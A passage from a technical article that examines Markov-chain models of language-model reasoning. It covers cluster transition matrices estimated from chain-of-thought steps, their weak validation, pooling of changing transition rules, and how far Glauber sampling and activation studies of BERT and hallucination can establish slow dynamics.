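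Another theorem limits what can be learned from a single line of reasoning. A learner trained by gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time to compute a value that depends only on the hard steps along a path if it is given only the path and its immediate surroundings. This is because some rare steps stay within a cluster but look the same locally as steps that leave it. Which steps matter depends on the whole graph, so a step's low probability isn't enough to show that it crosses a boundary between abstractions.

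Persistence would be a poor training target here. Like the agent in the maze, the reasoner learns during training to leave clusters sooner. This shortens the relaxation times, but the clusters are still the right units for planning.

These results assume that the clusters have similar sizes and mix quickly internally, that at most one hard step joins any two of them, and that the next assertion depends only on the present one. They also assume that the pretrained model's transition probabilities are almost exactly right. Kim and colleagues call this setup a toy model, and their theorems don't show that real reasoning has this structure.

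### A transition matrix from real reasoning

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) estimated a transition matrix from real text in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had three models with roughly two to seven billion parameters answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and split the answers into steps at markers such as "Step 1". They summarised each step by 64 numbers calculated from the model's final-layer activations, sorted the steps into five clusters with k-means, and counted the moves between clusters.

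As a check, they generated artificial sequences of clusters from the matrix and compared each cluster's average position with its average position in the real answers. The order of the five clusters matched in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but the average positions could differ a good deal. For one Llama cluster, the two averages were 3.9 and 6.5.

Matching the order is a weak test, partly because none of the 64 numbers can fall as the answer gets longer. They are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, and each new step adds a positive contribution to that matrix. The clusters may therefore reflect how much the model has written more than what kind of reasoning it is doing. Yu and colleagues named the clusters by hand, but the one they called "scenario description" comes fourth on average, later than one would expect a description of the scenario to appear.

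They don't check whether the sequence of clusters is Markovian, with a Chapman–Kolmogorov test or otherwise, and they don't report the matrix's eigenvalues. ("Spectral" in their method refers to the 64 numbers.) Their results therefore include no relaxation times and can't establish whether real reasoning moves slowly between clusters, as Kim and colleagues assume.

The eigenvalues would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If answers only move forward through the clusters, the eigenvalues are the probabilities of staying in each cluster, and the last cluster has an eigenvalue of 1 because answers never leave it. Many answers also have only a few steps, not enough to measure a relaxation time of ten steps.

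A single transition matrix may not be the right description. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) distinguishes problems in which every step follows the same transition rule from those in which the rule changes. In its theory, a worked example with T steps provides T observations of a shared rule, so a learner needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This reduction isn't guaranteed if the rule changes. Pooling different rules can also hide persistence completely. Suppose odd steps leave a yes-or-no state unchanged and even steps reverse it. The starting state can always be recovered from the current state and the step number, but the pooled matrix has ½ in every entry, so its second eigenvalue is zero.

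### From the text to the network

The Glauber experiments measure a property of BERT's output probabilities. Two networks that gave the same probabilities would have the same traps, even if one represented the subject of a text explicitly and the other used a huge table of phrases. Only the text carries over from one redraw to the next, so whatever persists in the chain must be a function of the text. The experiments don't show whether BERT computes that function internally.

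Yu and colleagues use activations, but they summarize them in 64 numbers, which discard the directions in activation space that a readout would need. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats the activations during generation as the state. It proposes one basin for correct answers and another for hallucinated ones, and finds that the two kinds of answer can start from the same state and separate at the first sampled token. The evidence comes from how generation responds to disturbances. It is consistent with two basins but doesn't establish a relaxation time for either.

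A more direct test would be to estimate the slow modes of the text from long Glauber chains at T = 1, then train a linear readout to recover them from BERT's activations. Resampling words in blocks would break up locked phrases in the chains. Training the same kind of readout on word counts would show how much of the slow structure was already available in the input.
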